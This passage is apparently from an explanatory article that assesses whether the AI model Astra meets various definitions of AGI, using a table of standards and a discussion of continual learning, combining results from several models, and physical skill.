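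The proofs are also weaker evidence about Astra than about AI in general. Astra did contribute mathematics of its own, including an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers, but a different model solved Navier–Stokes. Combining the best results of several systems can suggest a range of abilities that no single system has. Similarly, one system's failures may not apply to another. Halperin told Roytburg that AGI had absolutely not arrived, and mentioned that an AI had needed three hours of supervision to move his playlists to Spotify. But he had used GPT-5.6, and OpenAI said that Astra's biggest improvement was in operating a computer.

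Definitions of AGI differ on whether several systems can count together as AGI. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems" in its definition, so a combination of models could meet it. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring for each task but rule out ten completely separate systems. Hendrycks's measure scores each model separately.

### Which definitions are met

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? | What is missing |
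|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: an open-ended range of tasks, at any level | Yes, as did the models of 2023 | Nothing |
| Turing's imitation game | Probably, judging by earlier GPT models | A direct test of Astra |
| Legg: better than typical people at virtually all cognitive tasks | Not shown | Lasting learning, and reliability on simple tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: all ten abilities of an educated adult | Not shown; GPT-5 fell far short | Above all, storing long-term memories |
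| ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown | Open-ended settings |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not shown | Reliable work across most occupations, and physical skill on a strict reading |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Not as of September 2026 | Success on enough of the tasks |
| Hassabis: everything human brains have shown they can do | No | Original theories like Einstein's |
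| Wozniak's coffee test | No | A capable robot |

Agüera y Arcas can call Astra AGI without contradicting Walsh because his standard for AGI is much lower. Brockman's position is harder to defend under his own company's charter. Six models, including an updated Astra, later fell short when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work.

Models most often fall short of the stricter definitions in continual learning, the ability to learn from new experience without forgetting what one already knows. A new employee improves over months of corrections, but a model with fixed weights starts each job with the same abilities unless someone gives it a record of the last one. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, told Scienceline (2026) that some people are betting on continual learning as the way to AGI.

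Brockman regards the mechanism as a detail, and told Stratechery that letting models write notes to themselves had worked far better than anyone could reasonably have expected. He may be right in principle, since a definition based on abilities should not depend on where a memory is stored. But on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are much shorter than a human career, Astra's score fell by more than a third when it had to rely on its own notes.

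Only some definitions of AGI require physical skill. DeepMind's levels and the Marcus–Brundage bet leave it out, so advances in robotics would not change their results. A definition based on human jobs would include it, because nurses, for example, have to lift patients and find veins, which a model cannot do even if it has proved major theorems.
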